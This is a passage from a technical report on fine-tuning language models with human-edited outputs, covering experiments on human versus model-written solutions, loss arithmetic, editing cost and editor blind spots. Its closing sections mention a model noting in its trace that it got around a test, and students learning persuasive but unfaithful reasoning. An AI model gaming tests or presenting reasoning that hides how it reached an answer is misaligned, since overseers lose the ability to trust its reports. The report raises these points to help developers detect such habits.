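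NVIDIA then fine-tuned Nemotron on revised versions of its own responses, which raised its score from 85.0 to 88.4. NVIDIA had already trained Nemotron with RL, so this comes close to a final supervised stage with edited data. But a model trained on human edits wrote the revisions, and a reward model selected the best of many. Picking the best of 16 unedited responses scored 88.5 without further training, so selection may explain much of the gain.

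No published experiment appears to compare a student trained on human-edited versions of an RL-trained model's kept outputs with one trained on the unedited versions. The case for or against editing such data therefore rests on related evidence.

### When human text does worse than model text

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, compared human and model solutions as training data. They fine-tuned small base models on correct solutions written by people, on solutions by Gemma-2-27B-IT that reached the right answer, and on solutions by the same model that reached a wrong one. They also had that model paraphrase the human solutions without adding any detail. The table gives the best percentage accuracy each student reached on competition mathematics (MATH) or short Python programs (MBPP):

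| Student and task | Human solutions | Human solutions, paraphrased by a model | Model solutions, right answer | Model solutions, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, MATH | 17 | 20 | 23 | 19 |
| Gemma-2-9B, MATH | 30 | 37 | 34 | 32 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MBPP | 22 | 28 | 29 | 26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MBPP | 40 | 45 | 49 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MBPP | 28 | 46 | 47 | 45 |

Training on human solutions gave the lowest scores in every row, below even training on the model's own wrong solutions. For Gemma-2-2B on MATH, it gave the same accuracy as prompting the base model with four worked examples. Chandra and colleagues attribute this to how much the human solutions differ from the model's own way of writing. At the start of training, the model's loss was 0.86 on the human solutions and 0.57 on its own correct ones.

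Closeness cannot be the whole explanation. When the researchers asked Gemma-2-27B-IT for thoroughly flawed solutions, those solutions had an equally low starting loss (0.59), but the student trained on them scored 8%. Paraphrasing made the human solutions only slightly easier for the base model to predict, so it may have helped in other ways too. These students were base models that had never been through RL, but the RL-trained Qwen3-4B showed a similar pattern in the experiment by Xie and colleagues, where training on GSM8K's original solutions lowered its accuracy and training on its own correct solutions raised it.

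*Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) included human edits in a comparison of this kind. It used Python problems that CodeGen-Mono, an early coding model with 6.1 billion parameters, had failed in all 30 attempts. Annotators picked a failed program that looked easy to fix, described the error and fixed it with as few changes as possible. One program was supposed to add up the three lowest positive numbers in a list but did not exclude the negative ones, and the annotator fixed it by adding one line.

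The researchers also trained a second model to make repairs from the annotators' descriptions, and kept the ones that passed the tests. They then fine-tuned CodeGen-Mono on different solutions to the same 78 problems:

| Fine-tuning data | Solved in one attempt | Solved in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
| Reference solutions supplied with the problems | 22% | 63% |
| Programs repaired by people | 33% | 68% |
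| Programs repaired by a model from people's descriptions | 36% | 68% |
| Programs repaired by InstructGPT from its own descriptions | 25% | 59% |

Light repairs by people worked much better than reference solutions people wrote from scratch, which supports the idea that small edits keep the benefit of the model's own style. The model's repairs scored 3 points higher than people's repairs, but this is weak evidence because there were only 100 test problems. People's descriptions of the bugs seem to have mattered most. They covered 1.8 bugs on average, compared with 1.1 for InstructGPT's descriptions, which were sometimes irrelevant or wrong.

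### Which errors are worth correcting

Paying people to correct individual steps in mathematical reasoning traces may achieve little, because some errors hardly affect the student model. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) sorted 48,000 traces for 3,000 mathematics problems into 22,222 with the right answer and 25,778 with a wrong one, then fine-tuned base models on each set separately. Training on the traces with wrong answers produced most of the improvement that training on those with right answers did.

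Correctness mattered more in Countdown, the number puzzle from the Countdown-Code experiment, where one wrong operation makes the whole solution wrong. Chandra and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B solved 36% of these puzzles after training on correct solutions but only 16% after training on wrong ones.

The final answer is also a poor guide to which traces need editing. Chandra and colleagues read ten of Gemma-2-27B-IT's solutions with correct answers and found four fundamentally flawed, while six of ten with wrong answers had only minor problems. An editor who worked only on outputs rejected for wrong answers would never see, for example, the solution that counted the ways to choose four courses by adding three overlapping cases of 3 and happened to reach the correct total of 9.

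### The cost of unlikely words

The SFT loss rises steeply for words that the student finds unlikely. For a word the student would have chosen anyway, with a probability of 0.9, and for an editor's word with a probability of 0.001, the losses in nats (the unit for natural logarithms) are:

$$-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.1 \qquad\qquad -\ln 0.001 \approx 6.9$$

The loss on the editor's word is about 66 times the loss on the student's own word. The resulting update is also larger, but by a smaller factor. The gradient on the correct token's logit (its score before the model converts scores into probabilities) has size $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the student gives that token. This size is 0.1 for the student's own word and 0.999 for the editor's.

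In Yao and colleagues' data, the editors changed about 6% of the tokens. If each changed token had a probability of 0.001 and each of the rest 0.9, the changed tokens would account for about 80% of the loss and 39% of the total gradient on the logits. This extra weight is useful when an editor adds "Denies" before "chest pain", but unhelpful when an editor replaces "so" with "hence", because the student makes a large adjustment to learn the editor's taste. Shenfeld and colleagues found that larger shifts in a model's outputs tend to cause more forgetting.

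Editors can limit the damage by making the fewest changes that fix the fault, as Chen and colleagues instructed theirs to do. If a heavier rewrite is unavoidable, a model can paraphrase it into more familiar wording. Mixing in earlier training data protects older abilities, as it did for the clinical notes. Yao and colleagues warn that their data does not show which edits correct errors and which reflect personal preferences. A developer could ask editors to label each change, then leave matters of taste out of the dataset.

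### Corrected answers with uncorrected reasoning

A correction can fix the answer but break its connection to the reasoning. Suppose a trace for 17 × 6 gives 7 × 6 as 32, adds this to 60 and answers 92. If an editor changes only the 92 to 102, the trace now has 60 and 32 adding up to 102. An answer-matching program accepts this false positive, and the student trains on a conclusion that does not follow from its premises.

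Editors should therefore correct the first mistake and have the model rewrite everything after it. The checker can then test the new version like any other output. In a similar method by Chen and colleagues, annotators explained the fault, a model rewrote the program, and the new program was kept only if it passed the tests. The explanation should preferably not reveal the full solution. When Kim and colleagues trained a model on traces written with the solution in view, its accuracy fell sharply. If the teacher has already produced a sound output for the same prompt, using that output and discarding the faulty trace takes less work.

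### A few edits among hundreds of thousands of samples

Chen and colleagues' annotators took an average of 27 minutes per example, at a cost of $23. At that rate, editing the 600,000 reasoning samples in R1's final dataset would take 270,000 hours and cost almost $14 million. Long reasoning traces would probably take even longer to edit than the short functions those annotators repaired.

Editing a small share of the samples may hardly affect the student. Suppose people change 50 tokens in each of 1,000 outputs and leave the other 599,000 outputs alone. With the probabilities used above and 6,000 tokens per output, the edited tokens contribute only about 0.1% of the total loss, even though each has a far higher loss than an ordinary token. Meanwhile, the unedited outputs still train the student in the habit that the editors removed.

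DeepSeek avoids this in its warm-up data by having a model rewrite many traces, guided by a few human examples. The rewriting model may introduce its own habits, so people need to compare its versions with the originals. A developer can also train a reward model on the edits, as Chakrabarty and colleagues did, and use it to select among all the outputs. If editors keep fixing the same recognisable fault, a program that removes every output containing it will help more than correcting a sample by hand.

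### What editors cannot see

Human editors correct only the errors they notice. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) studied grade-school mathematics problems for which a program can verify the whole trace. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. More than half of these invalid traces had correct syntax and arithmetic but contained steps that violated the relations between quantities in the problem. An editor who read only for fluency and checked the arithmetic would approve these traces.

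Even experienced readers may struggle to edit a draft that contains false information. In *An Exploration of Post-Editing Effectiveness in Text Summarization* (Lai, Smith-Renner and colleagues, 2022), 72 participants either edited AI-written summaries or wrote their own. A draft helped people who knew little about the subject, but not when it contained inaccurate information. Editors therefore need reference answers, source documents or programs that check how the steps fit together. The HelpSteer3 team collected several opinions on each response and used the three that agreed most, because outlying judgements tended to be mistaken.

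Even careful reading will not find traits like those in the subliminal-learning experiments, because they pass through text that looks harmless. A developer has to test the trained model's behaviour to find them.

Editing the reasoning can also hide how the model reached its answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* reports that models trained on partly scrambled traces generated no traces that passed verification, yet were almost as accurate as models trained on clean traces. A trace can evidently help a model without being a valid derivation. The paper also warns that a trace's coherence can come from the training data rather than from the model's own reasoning, though it does not measure whether a trace reflects the computation behind the answer. A student trained on polished traces may learn to write persuasive reasoning regardless of how it reaches its answers, which is why DeepSeek's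 warning about trust matters.

The safer practice is to leave the trace as the teacher wrote it and edit only the solution that users read. DeepSeek did something close to this when it had such solutions written from R1-Zero's traces, requiring each solution to stay faithful to the trace and add no new reasoning steps. If a model mentions getting around a test in its trace, as GPT-4o-mini did, the developer should discard the whole output or keep it for study, because deleting the sentence would remove the evidence and might leave the habit in place.
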